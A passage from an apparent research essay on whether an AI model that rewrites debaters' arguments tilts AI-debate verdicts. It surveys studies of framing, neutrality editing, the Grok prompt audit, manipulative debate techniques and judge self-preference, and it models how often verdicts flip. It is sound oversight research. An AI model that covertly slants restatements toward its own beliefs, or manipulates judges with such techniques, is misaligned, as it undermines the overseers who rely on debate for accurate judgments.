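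The researchers also had people compare originals with paraphrases by Llama 3. The scale ran from −3 to 3, where positive scores meant the original sounded more persuasive, with 1 for a marginal difference and 2 for a moderate one. The average was 1.13. All these models are now old, and the choice of texts left more room for the language to become milder than stronger. The effect also depended on the model's instructions. When Pauli and colleagues told Llama 3 it was a tabloid journalist, its paraphrases were usually more persuasive than the originals.

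Pauli and colleagues measured persuasive style, which they distinguish from the strength of the evidence. Removing that style is more or less what a debate rewriter is for, and it does no harm if the emphasis is just decoration. But debaters also use emphasis to tell the judge how much a point matters. Imagine a critic who attacks a mathematical proof:

> Step 4 divides by zero. Nothing after it counts.

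A rewriter might turn this into "Step 4 involves a division by zero, which affects the later steps." This keeps the objection but makes it sound like one problem among several. If the other debater lists five good features of the proof, the judge may see five points on one side and one on the other.

A loss of emphasis therefore hurts a debater whose case depends on one decisive point more than a debater with many modest ones. The critic's case will often depend on one point, because a single fatal mistake is enough to refute a proof.

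### Framing with every fact intact

A rewriter can also weaken an argument while keeping every fact in it. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a city should close a tunnel, and the one who wants to keep it open writes:

> The inspectors could not reach the last 50 metres, but they examined the other 950 and found no cracks.

The rewriter produces this:

> Can we be sure that the tunnel is safe? The inspectors examined 950 metres and found no cracks, but they could not reach the last 50.

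The rewrite keeps every fact in the original. But the original mentions the part that the inspectors couldn't reach as a concession before its main point. The rewrite reverses the order, so the concession becomes the main point, and the word "gap" makes it sound like a failing. The opening question probably hurts the debater's case the most, because it shifts the burden of proof. The other debater was supposed to show that the city should close the tunnel, and now this one seems to have to prove that it is safe. Models may well add questions like this, since Llama often added headings to the essays that Huber and Niklaus studied.

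Current models frame political subjects unevenly when they write from scratch. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of matching requests about subjects on opposite sides of politics, such as gun control and the right to bear arms. Another model then compared the two responses, checking for 38 techniques such as adding caveats to only one side or demanding more proof from it. GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point critique of the religion itself when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the whole religion and blamed the harms on particular governments, movements and interpretations.

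On this scale, a model with no detectable difference in any pair would score 100%. Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest among the leading models, at 47.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%. GPT-5.5 was the judge for these scores, but the ranking stayed the same with other judges. Some of the differences may be justified, because some pairs, such as Obama and Reagan, match only loosely. A rewriter also has much less freedom than a model that writes a whole critique.

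Phan and colleagues note that each technique can be defensible in a single response, so the bias is detectable only across many responses. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to treat both sides alike, which raised its score from 20.9% to 61.5%. They warn that rewarding balance alone pushes a model toward hedging everything, so they multiplied the balance reward by a reward for helpfulness. A developer who trained a debate rewriter for balance would need something similar, or the rewriter could compress both cases until they are hard to tell apart.

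Two studies of summaries come closer to rewriting, because the model works from a source text. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems produced from BBC articles. In one example, a human writer reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. One system's summary left out the study and the species, and described South Africa as "hit by a growing scandal".

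Pastorino and Moosavi had three models vote on whether each summary framed the story, then corrected the results using an expert's labels for 320 summaries. Human-written summaries framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of health and science stories. The larger models often exceeded both figures. Training systems specifically to summarise these articles lowered their rates.

The correction makes precise comparisons difficult. It assigns 0.778 to every summary that the three models labelled as framed and 0.163 to every other summary, so no system can score outside that range. It also assumes that the voting models make the same mistakes about every system. More importantly, the study measures how often framing occurs but not which side it favours, so a system that framed every story could still favour each side half the time.

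Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, did record the direction of changes, but only for sentiment. They had four older models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, and used GPT-4o mini to label each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases.

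Much of the change in tone cancels out. When GPT-3.5 summarised product reviews, the label changed in 16.0% of cases, with 8.1% of the summaries more negative than their sources and 7.9% more positive. For the interviews, 10.6% were more negative and 14.2% more positive. The model changed the tone of about a fifth of the texts, but the net movement was small, so a high rate of altered framing is not enough to establish tilt.

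Alessa and colleagues also found that summaries matched the first third of a text more closely than the rest. The difference was usually small, and passed their threshold in 5.94% of cases. A rewriting model with the same tendency would favour debaters who put their strongest point first over those who build up to it, whichever side they were on.

### Neutrality rules and what counts as contested

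An operator who gives the rewriter good rules about neutral language may still get uneven framing. Under Wikipedia's rules, which are among the most developed, editors must not state opinions or seriously contested claims as facts, or facts as opinions. To apply these rules, an editor has to decide which claims are facts and which are contested, and a model will probably decide that partly from its prior. The one-sided hedging in the debate about the planets could therefore come from an attempt to follow the rules.

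*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models apply Wikipedia's neutrality rules, using passages that editors had changed because they weren't neutral. Three models were first asked to tell the biased versions from the corrected ones. The best accuracy with any set of instructions was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Given the same instructions and examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called too many passages biased and Mistral Medium called too few. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the models have different priors about what neutrality is.

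Some of GPT-4's mistakes would be serious in a debate. One passage reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, and GPT-4 labelled the passage as biased because it mistook the word for the writer's own opinion. A rewriter that made this mistake could delete a quotation that a debater needed as evidence.

The researchers then had GPT-4 correct 200 biased passages. It removed 79% of the words that the Wikipedia editors had removed, but the editors had removed only 37% of the words it removed. It changed about 14 words per passage, and the editors about 4. It also added more words than it removed, while the editors did the reverse.

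One passage said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" various conditions. The researchers had GPT-4 edit it directly, and also had it criticise the passage before editing. With the Wikipedia editor's version, that makes three supposedly neutral alternatives:

| Who edited it | New wording |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia editor | "treats" |
| GPT-4, after criticising the passage | "claims to treat" |
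| GPT-4, directly | "provides services" |

The editor's version implies that the treatment works, "claims to treat" implies that it may not, and "provides services" doesn't address the question. Ashkinaze and colleagues think GPT-4 may have followed the rules better than the editor, and for an encyclopedia they are probably right. In a debate about whether the treatment works, though, "claims to treat" would concede a point that the sceptical side was supposed to argue for.

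When 147 ordinary readers compared the edits without knowing who had made them, they chose GPT-4's direct edits as more neutral 70% of the time and more fluent 65% of the time. An operator who asked readers whether a rewriter's output seemed neutral could therefore approve it even if it had changed far more than necessary.

Telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary helped somewhat. When it edited directly, 47% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also removed, up from 37%. But it also left more of the biased language in place, removing 67% of the words the editors had removed, down from 77%. A newer model might do better on both measures, but it would still have to determine whether the herbal treatment works before it could classify "can treat" as a fact or an opinion.

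## Audits of AI rewriting and explanation in real use

Researchers wrote the instructions in most of the experiments so far. In real use, companies and ordinary users write their own, and a bad result can harm them. Studies of real use can show whether the same effects appear there, but what caused them is usually harder to tell.

### One line in X's instructions

The social network X has an "Explain this post" button, which prompts xAI's model Grok to give background on a post. X publishes the prompt behind the button, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could run it themselves. They used 78 posts about abortion from 2016 that were still online, half pro-choice and half pro-life, with no more than one from any account. Grok 4.1 Fast explained each post five times, each time in three one-sentence points, for a total of 1,170 claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim as supporting abortion,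 opposing it or neutral.

When Grok explained a pro-choice post, 35% of its claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. When it explained a pro-life post, most of its claims supported the post's side and only 4% opposed it. Grok therefore tended to support whichever post it was explaining, but it supported pro-life posts more. Tsirtsis and colleagues call the difference between the two rates of support the support bias and estimate it at 0.24 (95% credible interval 0.09 to 0.38), which implies that about 59% of the claims about pro-life posts supported them. Grok also contradicted pro-choice posts slightly more often than pro-life ones, a difference of 0.04.

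X's prompt contains four guidelines for a good explanation:

- Include only context that is relevant and is surprising, informative, educational or entertaining.
- Avoid stating the obvious.
- Provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective".
- Use scientific evidence, preferably peer-reviewed, and be critical of sources.

("Based" is online slang for being unafraid of unpopular opinions.) The researchers repeated the audit four times, leaving out a different guideline each time. Without the guideline about mainstream narratives, the support bias fell by 0.20, and neither bias was distinguishable from zero. No other guideline significantly increased both. The guideline about relevant context made Grok's claims more neutral and the one about scientific evidence made them less neutral, so an instruction can make a text blunter or milder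 without much favouring either side.

The line responsible tells the model to be objective and doesn't mention abortion. It may have helped the pro-life side because Grok treats the pro-choice position as mainstream. If so, the bias isn't strictly tilt, because it pushes away from that position. It would harm a debate just as much, and an operator who looked only for movement toward the model's own opinions would miss it. The nine models that edited posts about abortion for the same paper mostly pushed them toward support, but Grok wasn't among them, and explaining a post is a different task from editing one.

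A debate rewriter also needs instructions, and reasonable ones could favour a side in the same way. Suppose its house style requires it to flag claims that depart from standard reference works. In the debate about the planets, that rule would add a warning to the case for Mercury but not to the case for Venus. A rule to question conventional wisdom would do the opposite. Both rules apply equally to every debater, and an operator who read them without a particular debate in mind might approve either.

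The size of the bias is less certain than its cause. Explanations add material to a post, which gives the model more freedom than a restatement would. The audit also covered only one topic, with 39 old posts on each side. GPT-5.4 saw each claim without the post, so it may have counted a sentence that only reported the author's view as support for it. If it did this more often with pro-life views, that could account for some of the 0.24. But it labelled the claims in the same way whichever guidelines Grok had received, so its mistakes probably don't explain why removing one line from the guidelines removes most of the bias.

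Operators shouldn't assume that a model's developer has tested whether it nudges opinionated texts in one direction. Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether the European Union's AI Act requires developers to do so.

### Peer reviews and the criteria of judgment

Peer review is closer to debate because someone reads the reviews and then makes a decision. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Software from the company Pangram classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the conference prohibited AI-generated reviews and that senior researchers could see who had written each review, so reviewers had good reason to be careful about what they submitted.

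The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that had one review written entirely by a person and one written entirely by a model. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, and the human ones 4.13. (The paper's abstract calls this a full point and its main text calls it 10%, but the difference between these averages is 0.30, or about 7%.)

GPT-4o then identified the strengths and weaknesses that each review mentioned. The two kinds of review emphasised different things:

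| Criterion | Which reviews mentioned it more | How much more often |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | Human | 32% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | Human | 58% |
| Relevance | Human | 32% |
| Reproducibility | AI-generated | 136% |
| Scalability | AI-generated | 84% |

These are relative differences, and some are small in absolute terms. For example, about 17% of the human reviews praised a paper's clarity, compared with 12% or 13% of the AI-generated ones.

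Rewriting can decide a debate by changing the criteria, even if it keeps every fact. Suppose two debaters disagree about which method a laboratory should adopt. One says that her method is easier to understand and check, and the other says that his will still work on much larger problems. If the rewriter opens both cases with a sentence about how well each method scales, her case starts with a weakness and his with a strength. This is imposed framing, and a habit of discussing scale first is enough to cause it, even without an opinion about either method.

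The reviews don't prove that models cause such changes, because reviewers chose whether to use AI. Comparing two reviews of the same paper controls for the paper but not for the reviewer. Reviewers who are short of time or outside their field may be more likely to let a model write for them. They may also score more generously, and have less to say about clarity because they haven't read the paper closely. The classifier may also make mistakes, which Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge could introduce spurious correlations.

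The reviewers' prompts are also unknown. Some reviewers may have given the model only the paper, and others detailed notes to write up, which is much closer to rewriting. The reviewers may also have chosen the scores themselves. Randomly assigning reviewers to write up their notes with or without a model would answer most of these questions.

Still, a model might well neglect clarity because it can process tangled prose quickly and without tiring, so it may fail to detect what a human reader would struggle with. A debate rewriter with the same weakness could produce a restatement that is hard to follow and fail to detect the problem.

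Some evidence without the problem of self-selection comes from *DOCKET* (2026), in which researchers had models write comments on proposed US regulations. In the models' comments, 60% of claims were procedural, compared with 16% in comments from people. Claims based on personal experience almost disappeared, at 0.8%. Among the human commenters, industry groups wrote mainly about costs, law firms about whether the agency had the legal authority to act, and unions about safety. A regulator who read only the models' comments would get a much narrower idea of what was at stake.

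The models in that study were composing comments, so they had to select their own topics. A rewriting model is given text that already contains the debater's criteria, and a good one may keep them.

### Whether minority opinions survive a summary

Summaries of public consultations start from other people's arguments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task, using written opinions from people in the United States. To examine minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 answers to a question about tariffs and 1,000 to a question about how AI changes people's lives. They asked each participant whether their opinion differed from most people's, and measured how well the models' summaries represented each answer.

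Every model's summaries represented self-described minority opinions less well than other opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The scale compresses a five-point rating, on which these differences would be about two-thirds and one-sixth of a point, respectively.

The researchers also identified unusual answers automatically, by looking for texts whose embeddings were far from their neighbours'. For tariffs, they searched separately among supporters, opponents and neutral people, so an answer could count as unusual for its reason even if its position was common. One person, for example, supported tariffs because they restart conversations about race. Unusual answers scored 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When the researchers split the answers at random into groups of the same sizes, the difference was only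 0.001 to 0.002.

For debates, the unusual reasons matter more than the minority positions. A debater who defends a surprising answer often has to use an argument that few people have made, and these results suggest that a model is more likely to drop such an argument. But an answer can be unusual among 1,000 others without conflicting with the model's beliefs, so this may be a separate problem from tilt. A summary of 1,000 opinions also has to leave out most of the details, and it can reasonably give little space to the participant who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. A debate rewriter has only two cases to restate and no reason to drop the main argument of either.

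The measurement may exaggerate the difference. The scores came from a small model trained on 3,600 human judgments, and their correlation with people's ratings was about 0.48. That is much better than the best general-purpose model tested, at about 0.20, but it leaves plenty of room for error. If the scoring model has trouble recognising unusual opinions in a summary, it will score them low even when the summary reports them accurately. This problem wouldn't show up in randomly chosen groups, because they contain few unusual opinions. Many of the opinions that their holders described as minority views were also vague or uncertain, which makes them hard for any summary to represent.

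### Statements written for groups that disagree

The most thorough tests of bias in an AI intermediary come from the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind built to help groups find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. It works as follows:

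1. Each participant privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the group the winning statements.
5. The participants vote on these and write criticisms of the winner, and the system produces revised statements.

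To find out whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used embeddings to place the opinions and statements on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36, probably because the first statement leaned toward the majority's position and the minority objected.

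This suggests that letting debaters object to a rewrite could restore some of what it lost. But if the aim was proportional weight, the correction went too far. A debater trying to win would also have good reason to object to a fair restatement.

Participants also preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The raters saw no significant difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarised the group's opinions or in whether they included the minority's. A person who restates other people's arguments also has prior beliefs, so a rewriting model may still be the better choice even if it is biased.

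Reading the system's statements also changed people's minds. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points, but didn't change in groups whose members read one another's opinions directly. A restatement can therefore change readers' views when the original texts don't. This doesn't mean that the statements were biased, since statements by human mediators seemed to have a similar effect when the group preferred them.

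Tessler and colleagues checked whether the model's own bias was behind such changes in a virtual citizens' assembly, where 200 people discussed the same nine questions in small groups. They found some evidence that opinion across the groups had shifted in a common direction on five questions:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
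| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The proposals don't all belong to one side of politics, which counts against a simple political bias. All five shifts were toward agreement, which is consistent with a model that drifts toward positivity but could easily be chance, since five coin tosses all land the same way one time in sixteen. Opinion on a sixth proposal, free childcare from birth, moved toward opposition, but the change was not statistically significant.

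For each group, the researchers calculated the share of statements on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion, then tested whether groups with a larger share moved further toward agreement. The estimated relationship was positive but not statistically significant (0.11, standard error 0.07, p = 0.152), and they concluded that bias in the model didn't cause the shifts.

That conclusion is too strong. The estimate is compatible with no effect and with an effect about twice as large as the estimate. More importantly, the test can detect only differences between groups. If the model had pushed every group's statements toward agreement by the same amount, as a rewriting model might, no group would have had a larger share than another, and the test would have found nothing.

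Later work has focused on the system's design. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that developers should explicitly build principles of fairness into a mediator and keep checking that it follows them. They could do this in the rule for combining rankings, which anyone can inspect and change. An earlier version of the system could maximise either the average participant's predicted approval or that of the most dissatisfied participant. These two rules can select different statements from the same drafts, so the choice of rule, like a line in a prompt, can favour some participants before anyone writes anything.

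Other critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, and that Habermas himself never proposed steering deliberation toward consensus. A debate rewriter that aimed for consensus would have a more practical problem. The debaters for Mercury and Venus might both accept the statement that each planet is nearest to Earth by some measure, but that statement would give a judge no way to choose between them.

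## How much rewording it takes to change a verdict

A rewriter can change a debater's text without changing who wins. How often the winner changes depends on how much wording affects the judge's opinion and how close the debates were before the rewrite. For human judges, the best evidence on wording comes from Liu and colleagues, although they studied manipulative debaters, not rewriters.

### Detective debates with one side altered

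Liu and colleagues staged AI debates about four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debaters described the case, argued for their accusations and then rebutted each other. The judges hadn't read the story.

For each story, the researchers generated one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones, which makes 68 in all. In an altered debate, they replaced one side's argument and rebuttal with versions that used one of four techniques, and left the other side's speeches alone:

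- **Anchoring:** the debater presents one early fact as the reference point and keeps returning to it.
- **Verbosity:** the debater writes at greater length and adds a second reason.
- **Fallacy:** the debater uses a flawed form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon:** the debater describes ordinary evidence in legal or technical terms.

Half the alterations were to the side accusing the culprit and half to the side accusing the innocent suspect, so the effect of a technique could be separated from the effect of being right.

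Each of 369 people judged one debate. The first speaker won 66.9% of the votes when the first speaker's side was altered and 49.7% when the second speaker's side was. The difference is 17.2 points, so altering one side raised its share of the vote by half of that, or 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The first speaker won 70.8% of the votes in ordinary debates, more than in either altered condition. Taken at face value, altering the second speaker's speeches gained that speaker 21 points, while altering the first speaker's speeches lost that speaker 4. Only 72 people judged ordinary debates, so this could be chance. But the average of 8.6 points comes from comparing the two altered conditions, so it doesn't show that the techniques help both speakers equally.

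It also does not show which techniques work. The four estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and none was statistically significant on its own, with only about 75 judges per technique.

The average probably overstates the effect of an arbitrary rewording. Before recruiting anyone, Liu and colleagues had six AI models judge every altered debate. They kept a debate only if at least one model's verdict moved toward the altered side and none moved away, and regenerated the rest until they passed. In the final set, the models changed 97 of their 384 verdicts, but the selection rule guaranteed at least 64 of those changes.

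Some of the techniques changed more than the wording. A verbose debater gave an extra reason and extra facts, which a judge could reasonably give some weight, and the fallacies changed the reasoning. Jargon came closest to changing only the wording, and its estimated effect was 7.2 points, with an interval that included zero.

On the other hand, a rewriter might make a clue harder to find, which none of the four techniques did. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom. The culprit's pointed heels leave marks in thick carpet, while an innocent colonel has suspiciously large coat pockets. Of the judges who said they had relied on physical evidence, 29 of 34 were right, compared with 4 of 16 who gave other reasons. This is only a correlation, and people who already suspected the right person would naturally cite the evidence against her. But if even a modest part of the difference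 is causal, a rewriter that buried the heel marks in the middle of a long sentence could mislead judges more than any of the four techniques.

### How AI judges respond to paraphrase

An AI judge can give different verdicts on the same text. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o mini repeatedly compared the same two responses, its flip rate ranged from 0% on some questions to 46% on another. A paraphrase therefore has an effect only if it changes more verdicts than judging the original again would.

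Small edits often change verdicts no more than running the same text again does. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models assigned blame to the writer, the other party, both or neither. Removing a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail flipped 7.5% of verdicts, while the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of disputes when given the same text again.

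Changing the point of view flipped 24.3% of the verdicts. One version removed the forum's slang but kept the first person, and another told the story in the third person. In the third-person version, "I told my sister she couldn't bring her dog to my wedding" would become "The main person told their sister that she could not bring her dog to the wedding". Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited disputes and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

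This is close to what a debate rewriter does, since putting two advocates into a common style usually means removing their voices. However, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the judge's instructions to suit each format, so some of the 24.3% may come from the instructions. When they changed only where the instructions appeared or whether the verdict came before the explanation, agreement between the versions was 67.6%. *JudgeSense* (2026) also found that, across 25 AI judges, rewording the instructions nearly always reduced agreement by more than repeating them unchanged did.

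The flips were concentrated in ambiguous disputes. The less consistent a model's verdicts were across repeated runs on the same dispute, the more likely an edit was to flip its verdict, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.71 depending on the model. One would expect this if rewording shifts a model's judgment slightly in every dispute but changes the verdict only where it was already uncertain.

A high flip rate isn't evidence that a judge favours one side, because flips in opposite directions can cancel out. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), AI judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On one set of questions, changes in presentation caused 701 flips away from the correct answer and about 699 toward it. On another set, the numbers were 549 and about 525. The judges' individual verdicts were unreliable, but their overall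 accuracy hardly changed.

Two other experiments found that paraphrasing had almost no effect. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), two AI judges had to find the step where a process went wrong. Rewriting the reasoning at that step changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by 1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.35, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. The experiment rewrote only one step at a time, so the judges still had the rest of the record in its original wording.

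*Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports the other experiment, in which models read Reddit conversations and predicted whether a user would support or oppose an AI product such as DeepSeek. Paraphrasing the last message from another person moved the average prediction by −4%, while adding arguments that favoured the product moved it by 44.8%. If debate judges behave similarly, a rewriter that adds a helpful comparison to one side's case, as in the debate about the planets, is much more dangerous than one that only substitutes words.

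Changes of tone may matter too. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the odds that a judge's verdict would flip were 18.3 times as high with a change of sentiment as with a neutral note, and 2.5 times as high when the better response was made longer. If the neutral note flipped 2% of verdicts, for example, the change of sentiment would flip about 27%. These cues are deliberately strong, but the models that rewrote social media posts did change the posts' tone, often without any instruction to take a side.

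### Rewriting both sides

No published debate experiment seems to have compared verdicts on the original texts with verdicts after both sides were rewritten. The closest is *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which studied AI judges' tendency to prefer their own answers. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same style, either attractive or humorous, before the judge compared them. Llama 3.1 8B's measured preference for its own answers fell from 18.7% to 7.2% in the attractive style, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 8.4% to 5.9% in the humorous one.

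This is good evidence that a common style removes some of a judge's bias. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek-V3 introduced a bias of its own, because the experiment measured only whether the judges favoured themselves. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes a more drastic procedure, in which a model rewrites two responses so that they differ only in the answer they give. This prevents uneven wording, but it would also remove the arguments that a debate judge needs.

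A third experiment suggests how removing style might affect verdicts. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had AI judges choose between their own answer to a question about a long text and another model's answer, each with a short explanation. When the judge's own answer was wrong, replacing two words in that answer with synonyms raised the accuracy of four of the judges by 3 to 7 points. People who compared the explanations before and after the replacement found no difference in quality.

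Next, Mahbub and Feng had each judge rewrite the other model's answer in the judge's own style, so that both answers looked like its work. They expected this to help even more, but the judges chose their own wrong answers more often than before. They conclude that when the styles don't differ, a judge picks the answer it agrees with. If so, even a fair rewriter could make an AI judge rely more on what it already believes.

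Tilt is another possible explanation. In these cases, the judge believed a wrong answer while restating the case for the right one, and it may have restated that case badly. A rewriter with different beliefs from the judge's could separate the two explanations. Mahbub and Feng say that the effect of altering both answers remains unexplored. The preference they were trying to remove may also have been smaller than it looked. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected the baseline for such measurements, the estimate for Llama 3.3 70B on mathematics problems fell from 29.4% to 4.4%.

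Paraphrasing can also make a text slightly worse, whatever the rewriter believes. In *Argument Collapse* (2026), a model trained to predict which writing people prefer showed no significant preference between claims from AI essays and claims from human essays. When the human text was paraphrased, the model preferred the AI claims 64% of the time. A debate rewriter paraphrases both sides, so an equal loss in quality would favour neither, but an argument that relies on exact wording could lose more.

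### From tilt to flips

To get from a tilt to a number of flips, it helps to express both the tilt and the judge's margin in log-odds. A move from 50% to 58.6% is

ln(0.586 / 0.414) ≈ 0.35

Liu and colleagues' own regression gives 0.37, because in their model the first speaker starts at 61% and not at 50%.

The margin is the log-odds that the judge would give the rewriter's favoured side after reading the original texts. A tilt of size t flips the verdict when the margin is between −t and 0, which means that the judge leaned against that side by less than t. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that margins follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The share of debates that flip is then

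Φ(t / s) − 0.5

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Let s be 1.5, so that the judge's probability for the favoured side is between 18% and 82% in about two-thirds of debates. Call a debate close if the margin is within 0.5 of zero, which means a probability between 38% and 62%. About 26% of debates are close by this definition.

| Tilt in log-odds | Moves an undecided judge from 50% to | Share of all debates that flip | Share of close debates that flip |
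|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 52% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 55% | 5.3% | 20% |
| 0.35 | 59% | 9.2% | 35% |

Half of the close debates already lean toward the favoured side, so the rewriter can't flip them. So with a tilt of 0.35, it changes the result in about 70% of the other half.

The figures for all debates depend on the assumed spread of the margins. With a standard deviation of 1, a tilt of 0.35 flips 13.7% of debates, and with a standard deviation of 3 it flips 4.6%. If the standard deviation were 1.5, a well-calibrated judge, one whose stated probabilities match how often it is right, would be correct about 73% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge to be calibrated, and it was right in 77% of debates, which would correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.9, with 7% of debates flipping. The figures for close debates hardly depend on the spread, because margins near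 zero are always almost evenly distributed.

The size of the tilt is a bigger source of uncertainty, because nobody has measured a rewriter's tilt in log-odds. The 0.35 figure comes from an experiment in which researchers deliberately made one side more persuasive and kept the versions that worked on AI judges. The interval for that experiment runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, which would mean that 3% to 15% of all debates flip. That range doesn't account for any difference between a rewriter and a manipulative debater.

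A real tilt could well be smaller, because a rewriter isn't trying to persuade anyone and may copy the parts that matter most. In a survey for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), 13 of 16 human judges said they relied mostly on quotations from the source text, which a rewriter could leave untouched. But a tilt could also be larger, because a rewriter can weaken one side while strengthening the other, whereas each alteration by Liu and colleagues affected only one side. The stance shifts in rewritten posts and the FaithGap in summaries can't settle this, because neither measures how much a judge's opinion changes.

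These flips must also be weighed against the flips that a rewriter prevents. The same 8.6 points are a reason to use one, because removing the jargon and padding would take away a manipulative debater's advantage. That advantage might be even larger with AI judges. *Judging the Judges* compared formatted and plain versions of identical content, and four of its five AI judges preferred the formatted version in 73% to 97% of pairs, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average. However, a simple program could remove the formatting with no bias towards either side's answer.

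The comparison looks worse for the rewriter in training, because if both debaters learn to use jargon, their advantages roughly cancel, but a tilt keeps favouring the same answers, even in debates where it doesn't change the verdict. Arnesen and colleagues used the judge's confidence as the reward and found that this worked better than two transformations of it. With this reward and the margins assumed above, a tilt of 0.35 would raise the favoured side's reward by about 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower the other side's by the same amount.

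### When the rewriter is usually right

The obvious defence of a tilt is that it helps whenever the rewriter is usually right. Each flip either corrects a wrong verdict or overturns a right one. If 9.2% of debates flip and the favoured side is right in 70% of those, the gains are 6.4% of debates and the losses 2.8%, so accuracy rises by about 3.7 points. If the favoured side is right in only 40% of them, accuracy falls by about 1.8 points. With a tilt of 0.1, the corresponding changes are a gain of 1.1 points and a loss of 0.5. These are not trivial amounts, given that all the debaters' training in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points.

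A rewriter that is right about 70% of questions may be right less often in the debates whose verdicts it flips. In those debates, the judge leaned slightly against the rewriter's answer after reading the original arguments, giving it a probability between 41% and 50%. If the judge is well calibrated and already knows whatever the rewriter's belief is based on, the rewriter's answer is right in only about 46% of these debates, and favouring it lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points.

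The tilt helps such a judge only if the rewriter's belief contains information that the judge lacks. Suppose the rewriter is right on 70% of questions and its mistakes are independent of the judge's. By Bayes' rule, the favoured answer would then be right in about 66% of the flipped debates, and the defence would work. The defence is much weaker if the rewriter and judge have learned the same conventional wisdom, which is likely when both are language models trained on similar text.

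A rewriter that shares a belief with an AI judge could be particularly harmful, because debate may strengthen what the judge already believes. Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 either true or false beliefs about a topic before it judged debates. In one version, reading the debates made the judges with true beliefs 7.6 points more accurate and the judges with false beliefs 9.1 points less accurate. In another, the first group gained 2.0 points and the second lost 5.1. A rewriter with the same false belief would push such a judge further toward it.

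Human judges seem to need less help from a rewriter. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate without a rewriter raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% among people with mainstream beliefs and from 62.0% to 69.0% among people with sceptical ones.

A tilt that raises average accuracy can still lower accuracy on the questions that most need debate, where the truth looks unlikely. Suppose nine in ten of the flipped debates concern ordinary questions, on which the side the rewriter favours is right 75% of the time, and one in ten concerns a question whose obvious answer is usually wrong, on which the favoured side is right only 25% of the time. The favoured side is then right in 70% of the flipped debates, and overall accuracy rises by the same 3.7 points as before. If flips are equally common on both kinds of question, accuracy on the hard ones falls by 4.6 points.

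A supervisor might still want to use the rewriter's opinion, because a well-informed opinion is evidence. But a judge who reads a tilted restatement doesn't know that it contains the model's opinion, and mistakes that opinion for a weakness in the case for Mercury. If the judge were told that the model favours Venus, they could ask how reliable it is on questions of this kind and weigh its view accordingly.

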